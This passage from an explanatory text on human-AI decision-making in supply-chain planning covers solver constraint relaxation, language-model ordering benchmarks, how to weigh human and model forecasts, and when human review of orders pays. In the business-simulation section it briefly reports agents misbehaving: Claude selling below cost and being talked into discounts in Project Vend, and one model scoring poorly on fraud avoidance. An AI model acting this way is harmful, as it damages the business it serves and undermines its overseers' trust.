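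In one meeting, a planner asked for at least 600 units of a popular product. A second said that no product could take more than 40 per cent of the plant's output, and a third said that the plant could make only 1,000 units in all. These constraints conflict, because 40 per cent of 1,000 is 400. The solver, the program that searches for the best plan, found no feasible plan and listed the three as a minimal conflicting set, meaning that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. Mathematically, the firm could make only 400 units of the product, let it take 60 per cent of output, or expand the plant's capacity to 1,500 units. The solver could not determine which of these was realistic. The planner who had asked for 600 then suggested that the minimum might be flexible if some customer commitments could move to the following month.

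The team also put a price on constraints that planners wanted to protect. The solver could break such a constraint by an amount s, at a penalty of p for each unit, and then maximised

profit − p × s

summed over all the relaxed constraints. Suppose customers would buy all 600 units, and each one earns 300 more than the unit it displaces. If p is 200, the solver breaks the 40 per cent cap and makes 600. If p is 400, it keeps to the cap and makes 400, which costs the firm 200 × 300, or 60,000 in profit. The planner can then ask whether the cap is worth 60,000. DeJans recalls a procurement manager who discovered that a purchase minimum, negotiated three years earlier, was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars per planning cycle, and who removed it the same afternoon.

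Such a price leaves out any favours that a constraint helps secure, and DeJans notes that some of the supply planners' understandings with suppliers were never written down. It would be sensible to ask why a constraint exists before removing it, even if the person who agreed to it has left.

There were practical objections to the firm's first optimal plan, such as an awkward changeover between products and a supplier that was unlikely to increase output smoothly. The team therefore had the software produce several plans within a few per cent of the best profit. Planners could see, for instance, that the third-best plan avoided the changeover and cost 0.3 per cent of margin. Planners often know what is wrong with a plan only when they see it, so showing them several can reveal a constraint that nobody had thought to mention.

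Planners changed the goal too. A model that only maximised profit moved production sharply between products from month to month, and planners objected that "you cannot jerk a plant around like that". The team added a second step, which picks the plan with the smallest monthly swings among those with nearly the highest profit. Planners had always smoothed production by hand, and now the software could apply the rule every month.

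DeJans reports that over two years the new system yielded more than 40,000 additional finished units a year and nearly $400 million in additional profit. The firm is anonymous, the figures are approximate, and there was no comparison group. DeJans worked on the project, and the article lists his affiliation as Gurobi, which makes optimisation software. The case is therefore better evidence of how these tools work than of their financial benefit. It also doesn't show how much of the reported gain came from the planners' choices and how much from replacing dozens of spreadsheets with one shared model.

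### Whether invention still needs a person

Part of this search no longer needs a person. The care scheduler relaxes constraints on its own, and DeJans's team ran their model overnight with many combinations of penalties, demand targets and other settings. Those runs could reveal, for example, that lowering one target by 5 per cent allowed a much better plan. Both programs searched only among changes that people had made available to them. A language model can suggest actions that nobody has encoded, such as asking Carla to swap or borrowing a waiter from the restaurant next door.

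An agent's permitted outputs can limit the options it suggests more than its ability to come up with ideas does. Baek and colleagues' ordering agent, for example, had no way to ask a supplier to take back unsold stock. A firm that wants new options from an agent has to permit outputs in which the agent can propose them.

A seemingly new option from a language model can also be a mistake. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that even advanced models sometimes omit a key constraint when they formulate a problem. A model that omits Ben's wedding will propose putting him back on the café's roster for Saturday. The scheduler can catch this by checking the suggestion against every recorded rule, but the same check would reject Carla's swap, because she is recorded as unavailable. Somebody who knows both Ben and Carla has to tell the mistake from the good idea.

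Comparisons of ideas from people and language models need to measure average quality and variety separately, because a firm usually carries out only its best idea. Suppose ten ideas from staff have an average score of 50 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, while ten from a language model average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores follow a bell curve and the ideas are independent, the best staff idea will score about 73 on average, and the model's best about 68. A hundred ideas from the model would raise its best to about 73, but someone would have to read them all and recognise the best. If many of the hundred are variations on one suggestion, the best will score lower on average.

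A meta-analysis of experiments that combined people with AI found gains in creative tasks, but little of the evidence on idea generation comes from operational work. A judge can score an idea for a new product or a story by reading it, but an idea for Saturday's roster works only if it is legal, someone can arrange it in time, and Carla agrees. Research is also slow to be published. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) marks the March 2026 publication of a well-known field experiment on AI and knowledge workers, first released as a working paper in September 2023. Language models have changed a great deal since then, so a firm may learn little from a newly published result about the model it uses now.

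A firm can run its own comparison on problems that its scheduler cannot solve. For each problem, the manager writes down possible solutions before seeing the language model's, and someone who doesn't know the source of each solution checks whether it would have worked. Suppose that in 40 such cases the manager finds a workable solution in 30 and the model in 28. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in about 3 cases, and together they will solve about 37. If the model fails in every case where the manager fails, together they will solve only the manager's 30, though the model might still save her some time.

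## What language-model agents can now do in the human's place

A language model can turn a sentence such as "the factory canteen closes on Friday" into a smaller order. Until recently a person had to do this, because a forecasting model cannot take such a sentence as input. A language model can also use a product description, a calendar or a news report. If an agent reads the local paper every morning, the planner has less information that the agent lacks, though the planner may still hear a remark from the canteen manager at the counter.

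Understanding a sentence and choosing a good quantity are different skills, and the language models tested so far are better at the first.

### A formula and a language model, alone and together

In February 2026, Baek and colleagues published InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems. In 720 of them, demand is artificial and follows one of ten patterns, such as a stable mean, a sudden jump or a gradual decline. The other 600 use the 2019 weekly sales of 200 products from the fashion chain H&M, with real dates and a description of each product. Every problem starts with no stock and five past observations, and runs for 47 or 50 periods. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or after one to three periods with a one-in-four chance of never arriving.

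The score is the profit earned divided by the profit from selling every unit demanded with nothing left over. Losses count as zero. The shop's usual order of 117 would score about 0.93, because its expected cost of 28 is 7 per cent of the 400 it could earn in a perfect week. Scores on InventoryBench are much lower, partly because a shop that starts empty and waits four periods for its first delivery loses sales whatever it does.

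The team compared four arrangements. The results below are for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models they tried. The columns for steady and rising demand leave out the problems in which orders can go missing.

| Who forecasts and who orders | All problems | Steady demand | Rising demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.626 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.749 |
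| Formula recommends, language model orders | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Language model forecasts, formula orders | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.791 |

When demand is steady, the formula's assumptions are correct and the language model tends to find patterns in chance variation. In one problem with a true mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, demand reached 145. The model recorded a lasting rise and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. The next five values were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. When demand really is rising, this tendency to treat variation as change helps, and it works best to have the model forecast and the formula do the arithmetic. The model also used knowledge that the formula lacked, predicting strong swimwear sales in March and weak ones in November although it had never been given a full year of data.

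### Lost orders and a better formula

Most of the overall gain came from the problems in which some orders never arrive. The formula counts every undelivered unit as in transit, so a few lost shipments can reduce its recommended order to zero. In one example, it recommended ordering 0 units of a strap top because it counted 936 as in transit. The agent worked out that several shipments were long overdue, counted only 390 units, and ordered 210. Across all problems of this kind, the formula scored 0.154 and the agent advised by the formula scored 0.385. These problems make up a third of the benchmark, so they contribute 0.077 of the total improvement of 0.093.

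A gain this concentrated suggests that a better formula could capture much of it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a formula, *SabreAgent*, at the Chinese retailer JD.com. It scored 0.631 on the same 1,320 problems without calling a language model during the simulated year. The system combines several simple forecasts, giving more weight to those that have recently been accurate. It then simulates many possible futures to estimate how much stock will be on the shelf when an order arrives. Where orders can go missing, it estimates how often they arrive and tests several ordering rules against the simulated futures. It also caps how much it orders after a loss.

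While the system was being designed, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, drew a 52-week seasonal curve for each real product from its description and proposed ordering rules, which a program then scored on separate practice problems. Without these two contributions the system scored 0.618, so the language model added about 0.014 and conventional methods accounted for the rest. Liu and colleagues also let the same model adjust the finished system's orders every period, within limits, on 124 problems. This produced a clear gain in only one of the benchmark's six categories, real products with unreliable deliveries.

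The size of this lead warrants some caution because the team built its method around the benchmark's particular costs and acknowledges limits on the independence of the test. The system could also determine from the benchmark's accounts, one period later, whether an order had been lost, while a real shop would usually have to ask the supplier. But the system also came first in the categories where every order arrives, so this information cannot explain the whole lead.

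Other researchers are shifting from having language models place orders to having them design the ordering rules. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) has the model write a reusable rule for inventory, queues or product ranges. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), which compares many inventory methods, found that having a language model produce raw orders every period was "too slow and brittle", and that having it set a strategy once per run was more workable.

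It is harder to judge how well a large current model would place the orders itself. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard*, by Liu and colleagues, accepts new methods, but in September 2026 its ten public results were still the formula and the nine combinations in the original study. Those nine all use small, fast models.

### Orders that hardly respond to costs

A good order depends on the critical fractile as well as the forecast. To test whether each method responded to costs, Baek and colleagues measured the share of periods that ended with stock left over, which should rise as running short becomes more expensive. When the critical fractile went from 0.5 to 0.95, this share rose from 47 to 60 per cent for the formula, but only from 74 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash working alone. The model usually had stock left over, whether or not the costs justified it. Delivery delays prevent any method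 from matching the fractile exactly, so only the size of the change is informative.

Suppose an agent always aims for a 75 per cent chance of meeting demand, which for the shop's product means ordering about 113. If a missing unit and a leftover unit each cost 1, the best order is 100, and ordering 113 raises the expected cost from 16 to about 19. If a missing unit instead costs 19 and a leftover unit still costs 1, the best order is 133, and ordering 113 raises the expected cost from 41 to about 73. An auditor who looked only at the agent's forecasts would find nothing wrong in either case.

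Baek and colleagues note that this agrees with *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), which studies ordering biases in language models. People make a related mistake in laboratory versions of the problem, ordering too much of low-margin goods and too little of high-margin ones, so a human reviewer is an unreliable remedy for this bias. Letting the formula calculate the order works better. When the language model supplied only the forecast, the share of periods with leftovers rose from 59 to 69 per cent, most of the way to the formula's own response.

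### Adding a person

In the team's classroom experiment, 69 volunteers each played up to three ordering games. Each game used a different arrangement and a different product: a swimwear product, a blazer or a pair of trousers. The team randomly assigned arrangements to products and had registered its hypotheses beforehand.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula recommends, person orders | 0.466 |
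| Agent alone (with the formula's recommendation) | 0.482 |
| Agent recommends and explains, person orders | 0.534 |
| Agent orders, person advises every four periods | 0.464 |

People with the agent's advice did better than people with only the formula and better than the agent by itself. This result is statistically strong but unusual, since many earlier experiments found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. People added 0.09 to the formula's score but only 0.05 to the agent's. Periodic guidance did not appear to help, since the agent scored slightly higher without it. Baek and colleagues warn that better models, or better ways of passing on advice, could change this.

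Participants saw only the information the agent saw, and they improved on its orders by the same kind of reasoning. In the trousers game, a quarter of orders never arrived, and the agent did not always detect this. Participants ordered more than it recommended in the later periods, and one wrote in the guidance box that the figure for stock in transit was inaccurate. In the blazer game, participants ordered less in summer and more towards autumn. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and language models reason in similar ways but make partly different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

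The experiment could understate the value of a real planner, who often knows things the agent doesn't. It could also overstate that value, because these students gave one product their full attention, whereas a planner with 400 approvals to get through has only seconds for each.

### How many participants gained

An average gain does not prove that anyone did better with the agent than both they and the agent would have done separately. If weak players copied the agent and strong players ignored it, the average result would beat both the agent alone and the average person alone, even though no individual had outperformed the better of the two.

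To test for this, let a be the better of two scores for one participant, their own without the agent and the agent's without them. Let b be their score when working with the agent. The participant gains if b is greater than a. Nobody plays the same game both ways for the first time, so no one can observe a and b for the same person. But the team could estimate how each is distributed across people. Write F_a(t) for the share of people whose a is at most t, and F_b(t) for the share whose b is at most t. Then

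share who gain ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t) over all t

For example, suppose a is at most 0.5 for 70 per cent of people, and b is above 0.5 for 60 per cent. The two groups add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of people belong to both, and all of them have gained. Trying every threshold and keeping the largest result gives the strongest bound.

The claim that at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants benefited comes from estimates of 60.5 per cent for swimwear, 30.2 per cent for the blazer and 35.9 per cent for the trousers. The comparison case without the agent still included the formula's recommendation.

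These bounds are less reliable than they look. The 187 completed games are split across nine combinations of product and arrangement, about 21 games each. Even if two groups of 21 scores come from the same distribution, the largest gap between them in one direction averages about 17 percentage points by chance. The estimate also can't fall below zero, so a confidence interval that excludes zero is weak evidence. The average gain over the better of the two separate scores is a safer measure. It was 0.048 for swimwear, −0.012 for the blazer and 0.022 for the trousers, and only the swimwear figure was clearly different from zero.

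### A simulated year in business

Language-model agents have also been tested on running a small business, a broader task than ordering one product. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent ran a simulated vending machine, finding suppliers, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best models usually made money, but every model had runs that collapsed, often after it misread a delivery date. In Project Vend, also in 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost and staff talked it into discounts. A second phase with newer models and stricter procedures went better.

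In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each made five attempts to run a simulated online shop for a year, using tools for market research, bargaining with suppliers, pricing and shipping. A fixed program determined what customers bought and which prices suppliers accepted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with about 14 times its starting money, but it ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. Two runs of GPT-5.5 failed as early as day 17, before the shop had received any money from sales.

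*MerchantBench* (2026) compares eight models with three people who had never run an online shop. According to its summary, the best combination of model and software ended 365 simulated days with 27.3 per cent of the people's average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting or failed to respond to delayed feedback. Others stored a wrong assumption in memory and kept building on it. Three beginners are a small comparison group, and the two benchmarks' results are hard to compare because their markets, tools and starting conditions differ. Together, they still show that a model can earn a great deal in one simulated market without being dependable across runs or tasks.

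Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making a mistake that ruins the business, it has about a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year without one. If the daily chance is 1 in 100, that falls to less than 3 per cent. A person who checks the accounts weekly can prevent many of these failures if the mistakes take longer than a week to become fatal. A weekly check is too slow to stop an agent from spending all its cash on stock in one afternoon, so that risk needs a spending limit instead.

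### Why different errors help

Suppose the planner and the agent each estimate next week's mean demand. The planner's errors have standard deviation σₚ, the agent's σₐ, and the correlation between them is ρ. If neither estimate is biased, the most accurate weighted average gives the planner's estimate a weight of

(σₐ² − ρσₐσₚ) / (σₐ² + σₚ² − 2ρσₐσₚ)

This is positive only if ρ is below σₐ/σₚ. So a planner less accurate than the agent can still improve the estimate, as long as their errors are not too strongly correlated. The table shows the error of the best weighted average as the agent improves and the planner's own error stays at 10 units.

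| Agent's error | Best combination, unrelated errors | Best combination, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

If the planner's and the agent's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the planner's estimate adds nothing once the agent is twice as accurate. When the errors are unrelated, the planner's estimate always adds something, provided the two estimates are weighted correctly. For example, if the planner's error is 10 and the agent's is 5, averaging them equally gives an error of 5.6, which is worse than using the agent's estimate alone.

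In practice, nobody knows exactly how accurate a new model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's prediction despite this. A guaranteed gain exists only if

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's predictions that is error)

Here δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person is willing to assume, and γ is the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors. If a quarter of the variation in a planner's predictions is error, γ must be less than a quarter of δ. When the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the condition holds for any AI whose predictions have at least some minimum covariance with the truth.

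Forecasting contests are good for measuring the correlation between human and model errors, because people and models answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and published data series. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963. After a statistical correction, combining human and model forecasts did not improve on the human forecasts alone.

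Part of that correlation comes from the form of the questions. When an event either happens or doesn't, and the error is the forecast minus the outcome, two people who both forecast 50 per cent always make identical errors. Even two forecasters who guess independently around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would have errors correlated at about 0.96. So the correlation does not prove that GPT-5 and the human forecasters reasoned alike.

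On 43 survey experiments in the social sciences, where the task was to predict the size of an effect, the correlation was only 0.216. Combining the forecasts reduced the squared error of the corrected human forecasts by about 3 per cent. Byun and Wilder also tried prompting the model to correct human errors or take a contrary view. The contrary prompt on the survey experiments was the only combination of prompt and dataset that produced a negative correlation. It raised the improvement to about 6 per cent, even though the model's own forecasts became less accurate.

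### Will human review still be worth it?

The participants in the classroom experiment helped because they noticed lost orders and seasons that the agent had missed. Better agents will miss fewer of them. SabreAgent scored 0.093 higher on the benchmark than the best language-model agent, a larger gain than the 0.05 that people added in the classroom, although the two tests used different problems. Agents will also gain access to more of a firm's emails, calendars and supplier messages, so planners will have less information that the agents lack.

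Human review can also stop being worth its cost long before it stops improving decisions. The shop's weekly demand varies by 20 units however good the forecast is. Suppose the planner and the agent make unrelated errors in estimating mean demand. When both have an error of 10, optimally combining their estimates lowers the shop's expected cost by about 1.6 a week. When the agent's error falls to 5, the saving falls to about 0.2 a week, which is less than a planner's review would cost.

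A tip that the factory is closing, however, saved 29 in a single week. A better model without that information does not reduce this saving. This is probably the best reason to expect some human contributions to last, but it is a stronger argument for having a planner talk to customers and suppliers than for having one read the agent's reasons and approve its decisions.

People also have a lasting role in catching errors that affect many products. If a planner checks one order and finds that the agent has misread the supplier's holiday dates, the correction can apply to every order from that supplier. The check can then prevent much more loss than the error in that one order would cause. Other copies of the same model would be a poor substitute for the planner, because they are likely to misread the dates too.

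In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) accept that useful differences between people and AI may disappear as systems improve, but they give other reasons for people to stay involved. People may need to authorise decisions they are responsible for, and may want to keep skills they would lose without practice. Their main argument is that some goals become clear only as people respond to possible results. Someone may think quality and cost matter equally, then care more about quality after seeing that the better options cost only slightly more.

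The manufacturer's planners did something similar when they asked for smoother production only after seeing a profitable plan without it. Such questions rarely arise with a weekly sock order, because its costs are known, its history is long, and people have already seen how last week's order turned out. This argument therefore supports keeping people in charge of goals and limits, but gives little reason to have them approve each order.

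A firm can check whether its reviewers still improve the agent's forecasts by having planners write down their own estimates for a sample of products before seeing the agent's, then comparing both with actual demand. If neither side is biased, the planner's estimate should get some weight when the covariance of the two sets of errors is smaller than the variance of the agent's errors. The correlation alone can be misleading because chance variation in demand affects both sets. Suppose the agent's error in the mean is 5, the planner's is 10, and their correlation is 0.2. Measured against actual sales, the errors have a correlation of 0.89, but their covariance is 410 and the agent's variance is 425, so the planner's estimate still improves the forecast, though by less than 0.1 a week. The firm would need to repeat the check whenever it changes the model, since a new version may make different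 errors as well as fewer.

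## Choosing which decisions people keep

The tip about the factory saved the shop 29 in one week, while the planner's own estimate of demand in an ordinary week was worth less than 0.1. A planner who spends the same few seconds on every order uses most of the day on orders that need no change and has no time left to ring the factory. A firm can avoid this by working out what a review is worth for each kind of order.

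### The value of a review

A review costs the planner's time even if the order stays as it was. It earns money only when the planner changes something, and some changes do harm. So a person should review an order when

(chance of a helpful change × its gain) − (chance of a harmful change × its loss) > cost of the review

Suppose a firm places 1,000 orders a week. A planner who costs 40 an hour takes three minutes to review an order, so each review costs 2. Of the 1,000 orders, 800 are routine and 200 are unusual, for example because the product is new or the supplier is unreliable.

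| | Routine orders | Unusual orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per week | 800 | 200 |
| Share that planners change | 3% | 30% |
| Changes that help | 40%, gaining 50 each | 65%, gaining 80 each |
| Changes that harm | 60%, losing 50 each | 35%, losing 60 each |
| Effect of the changes, per order reviewed | −0.30 | +9.30 |
| The same, after the review cost of 2 | −2.30 | +7.30 |
| Total for the week | −1,840 | +1,460 |

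Reviewing an unusual order gains an average of 0.30 × (0.65 × 80 − 0.35 × 60) − 2 = 7.30. Reviewing all 1,000 orders loses 380 a week compared with reviewing none, while reviewing only the unusual ones gains 1,460.

Better planners would not make the routine reviews worthwhile. Even if every change to a routine order helped, the changes would earn 0.03 × 50, or 1.50 per order, and the review would still cost 2. Reviews of unusual orders have more room for error, since they pay as long as about 48 per cent of the changes help. (The law requires a person in some decisions whatever the sum says.)

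Few firms know these numbers when they start. To find them, a firm can log its recommendations, overrides and outcomes, estimate what would have happened without each override, and predict where review helps. It can then set a threshold for sending orders to a planner and continue reviewing a random sample of the rest.

### Records and forecast value added

The log needs the system's original recommendation, the order placed, and the outcome. It should also include the stock position, the model version, the review time, and the planner's reason for any change. Recommendations that the planner accepted unchanged need a row too, because reviewing them took just as much work. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, would also count unresolved exceptions and the times users rightly rejected a forecast.

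Many firms summarise such a log with forecast value added, which measures how much each step in the forecasting process improves or worsens the forecast. In an example from *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013), a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales, has an average error of 50 per cent. The statistical model reduces the error to 40 per cent, a value added of 10 percentage points, and management overrides raise it to 42 per cent, a value added of −2 points. The analysis needs only the three forecasts and actual sales for each item and week, so 100 items over a year make 5,200 rows.

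*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that practitioners regard any step that doesn't improve the forecast as waste. But the average effect of overrides can hide the ones worth keeping. If overrides improve accuracy by 10 points on a fifth of products and worsen it by 5 points on the rest, the average is −2. Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer goods company, found the same average for its overrides in 2011 and used histograms to see how value added varied within a group of products. Overrides can also be corrected. Fildes and colleagues analyzed 147,000 forecasts and found that removing the bias from planners' adjusted forecasts improved them.

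People make some overrides only because their firm asks for them. The mattress maker Tempur-Pedic used to require its salespeople to adjust every statistical forecast. The manager in charge replaced that requirement with a challenge to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer, and Gilliland reports that this reduced frivolous changes.

Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, objects that the measure can't distinguish insight from luck. For example, a marketing manager may raise a forecast because of a new slogan, and sales may then rise because of the weather. The objection is fair for a single change, but a planner is unlikely to stay lucky over many changes. If half of all changes would help by chance, a planner who improves 130 forecasts out of 200 almost certainly has some insight, even if some of the stated reasons were wrong.

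Doherty's objection that accuracy is different from money is harder to answer. For the shop, a forecast 30 units too high costs about 47 a week, while one 30 units too low costs about 68. A firm therefore has to convert forecast errors into costs before using them to decide what to review.

### What would have happened without the override

The firm can check the system's forecast and the planner's against the same actual demand, but to compare their orders it has to work out what the system's order would have earned.

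Suppose the system recommends 117 units, the planner orders 140, and customers buy 125. The planner's order leaves 15 units unsold, which costs 15. The system's order would have fallen 8 units short, which would have cost 32, so the override saved 17. If the unsold units can be sold later, they also reduce the next order, so a fair comparison has to simulate both choices until their stock levels are equal.

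Suppose the planner orders 77 instead and the shop sells all 77. The override saved 25 if 80 people wanted one, but lost 125 if 110 did. The two orders cost the same when demand is 85, but the shop records 77 sales in every case. Mistaking such sales for demand is called censorship bias, and *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes how it can also affect the next order. A store manager who makes this mistake after running out finds the system's proposal too high and again orders less than it proposes.

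Some decisions leave data on the outcomes of only one option. *Human decisions and machine predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, compares an algorithm with judges who decide which defendants await trial at home. The records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Similarly, a firm that refuses credit to some customers can't observe whether they would have repaid it.

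Looking only at the orders that planners changed is misleading, even when the firm knows what each change achieved. In the example, planners change 24 routine orders and 60 unusual ones each week, and these 84 changes gain 1,620, or about 19 each. A manager who saw only these changes would probably conclude that planners should review everything. But this figure leaves out the 916 reviews that changed nothing, which account for most of the 2,000 that the reviews cost.

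Comparing overridden orders with untouched ones also doesn't show whether overrides help. Planners tend to step in when a week already looks difficult, so the orders they change may cost more even if the changes reduce costs. Suppose overridden orders cost 60 each on average and untouched ones 28. Without the planners' changes, the overridden orders might have cost 75. *Phorecaster365* notes that an association between overrides and errors doesn't establish that the reviewer caused the difference.

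### Randomised holdouts

In a randomised holdout, the firm sends out a random selection of orders as recommended, without review, so difficult ones are about equally common among the reviewed and unreviewed orders. The difference in average results therefore measures the effect of review. If the firm measures results in profit, it also doesn't have to estimate demand it didn't observe. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price most products and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe two field experiments that Zalando used to measure how these overrides affect its results.

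The main drawback is the number of orders required. Suppose the results of individual unusual orders have a standard deviation of 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the net gain of 7.30, the firm would need about 2,900 orders with review and 2,900 without, which would take about 29 weeks. For routine orders, where the net effect is only 2.30, the same test would take nearly a year and a half.

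Randomising after the planner has decided is faster. The planner reviews an order as usual, and if they change it, the computer picks at random between the planner's version and the system's. The comparison uses only changed orders, and each change has a larger average effect (31) than each review. Because only 30 per cent of reviews lead to a change, the changes to unusual orders must gain about 6.70 on average to pay for all the reviews. The firm needs about 265 changed orders in each group, or nine weeks, to show with the same confidence that the changes gain this much.

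Planners will dislike having half their changes thrown away. They should be able to exempt an order before the draw, for example when the system has made an obvious mistake or someone's safety is at stake. The results then apply only to the remaining changes. Orders can also affect one another. If two products share a lorry, adding units of one leaves less room for the other, so it's better to randomise whole lorries or stores.

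An experiment directly compares only the arrangements it tests. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Giving workers an algorithm's assessment reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, and the workers did not follow the assessment mechanically. The study also concludes that workers with the algorithm would do better than full automation. This second finding is more relevant to deciding whether to keep people, but it is less certain because it relies on calculations of what automation would have done.

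An easier test can show whether an experiment is worth running. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a statistical test of whether experts use information that no algorithm could get from the recorded data. A simple version for the shop would compare pairs of products that have the same model inputs but different forecasts from the planner. If the planner has no extra information, the product with the higher forecast will have the higher demand in about half of the pairs. In a sample of 20 pairs, this would happen in 15 or more by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

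The paper applies its test to emergency doctors treating patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and argues that an algorithm's higher accuracy is not enough to justify automation. People can improve on the algorithm only if they pass such a test, but passing doesn't guarantee that they will, since a well-informed planner may still change the order by too much.

### Targeted automation

Once a firm has estimated what past overrides achieved, it can train a model on those estimates to predict which future orders a planner would improve. The model can use only facts known before the review, such as the product's age, the supplier's record and how far the recommendation is from the usual order. In *Human-machine interaction in order decisions*, planners changed orders in directions that suited their own targets, so a model trained only to predict overrides could send them more of the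 orders they like to change rather than those they would improve.

Targeted automation predicts how likely human review is to improve each decision, and automates only the decisions in which review would add too little to justify its cost. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025) developed it in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, using four years of purchasing data from a large maker of materials-handling equipment. The data covered more than 475,000 order decisions, according to *Human in the Loop 4.0* (2026), an idw press release about the study. The team trained several machine-learning classifiers to estimate the chance that a planner would improve the system's recommendation for each order.

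They then chose how high this chance must be for an order to go to a planner. An earlier version of the threshold appears in slides by Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*. Let q be the chance that the planner improves the order, p the value of an improvement, s the average loss when the planner doesn't improve it, and c the cost of the planner's time. Review pays if

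q × p − (1 − q) × s − c > 0

which is the same as

q > (s + c) / (p + s)

This resembles the newsvendor problem, because the firm weighs the cost of automating too much against the cost of automating too little. In the example, p is 80 for unusual orders. Planners leave alone most of the orders they fail to improve, so s averages about 8 and the threshold is about 11 per cent. Planners improve 19.5 per cent of unusual orders (0.30 × 0.65), which is above the threshold, so these orders go to review. Planners improve 1.2 per cent of routine orders, which is below the threshold of about 6 per cent, so the firm automates them.

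The published method automated about 84 per cent of recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than random automation would. Automating 84 per cent at random would keep 16 per cent of the improvements. If "three times more" means three times as many, the method kept about 48 per cent, so the firm would lose roughly half of the improvements because planners would no longer review the recommendations they applied to. Automation can still be worthwhile, because it also removes planners' harmful changes and saves most of the review time.

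Even the orders left to planners seldom need a change. Imdahl's slides describe a version that automated more than 70 per cent of orders. Planners changed 5.9 per cent of the rest, and 47 per cent of those changes were improvements, so a planner would review about 36 orders for each improvement. If each review cost 2, an improvement would have to be worth at least 72, plus any losses from unsuccessful changes, to justify the reviews. Such values are plausible for this firm, which buys parts for building vehicles, because one missing part may hold up a whole machine. They would be much less plausible for a firm placing a weekly order of socks.

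Some overrides are so predictable that the system can make them itself. The same slides describe a 2022 field experiment by Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem in a warehouse where software recommended which box workers should use. Workers changed the box in 5.8 per cent of cases, usually to a larger one, and switching increased packing time by about 50 per cent. New software predicted when a worker would switch to a larger box and recommended that box from the start. Workers then switched far less often, which saved an estimated $2.6 million.

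### Why some routine orders stay under review

When a firm automates an order, it gets no record of what a planner would have done. If the classifier wrongly labels one supplier's orders as routine, planners never see them, so the classifier gets no data that would correct the mistake or show that the orders have changed. Imdahl and colleagues therefore include the value of learning when they set the threshold, so that planners still review some orders that the immediate gain alone wouldn't justify reviewing. Their classifiers stayed accurate over time, even though automation removed outcomes from the training data and the data shifted substantially.

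Reviewing a small random sample of the routine orders is a simple way to keep learning. If the firm in the example reviews 16 of its 800 each week, this costs 16 × 2.30, or about 37, and reduces the weekly gain from 1,460 to 1,423. Each routine order has a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so each sampled order should count 50 times when the firm retrains the classifier. The planner should see these orders mixed with the unusual ones and with nothing to mark them out, because a planner who can identify them may give them less attention.

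Such a sample can detect a large change quickly. When planners change 3 per cent of routine orders, the chance that they will change three or more of the 16 in one week is only about 1 per cent. If routine orders became like the unusual ones, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent, and leaving all 800 automated would cost the firm 5,840 a week in missed gains. If the sample reveals the change ten weeks before other signs would, it saves about 58,000, enough to pay for 1,600 weeks of sampling.

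A sample of sixteen reviews a week takes much longer to detect whether planners' changes have become more helpful. It produces about one change every two weeks, so collecting 100 would take four years. A firm that needs to know sooner can sample more of the orders just below the threshold, where a small prediction error matters most. It can also release a few unusual orders without review to check whether reviewing them is still worthwhile. Releasing 10 a week would cost about 73.

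### Thresholds on the model's confidence

Confidence thresholds are simpler than targeted automation because they need no record of overrides. The system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that the best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

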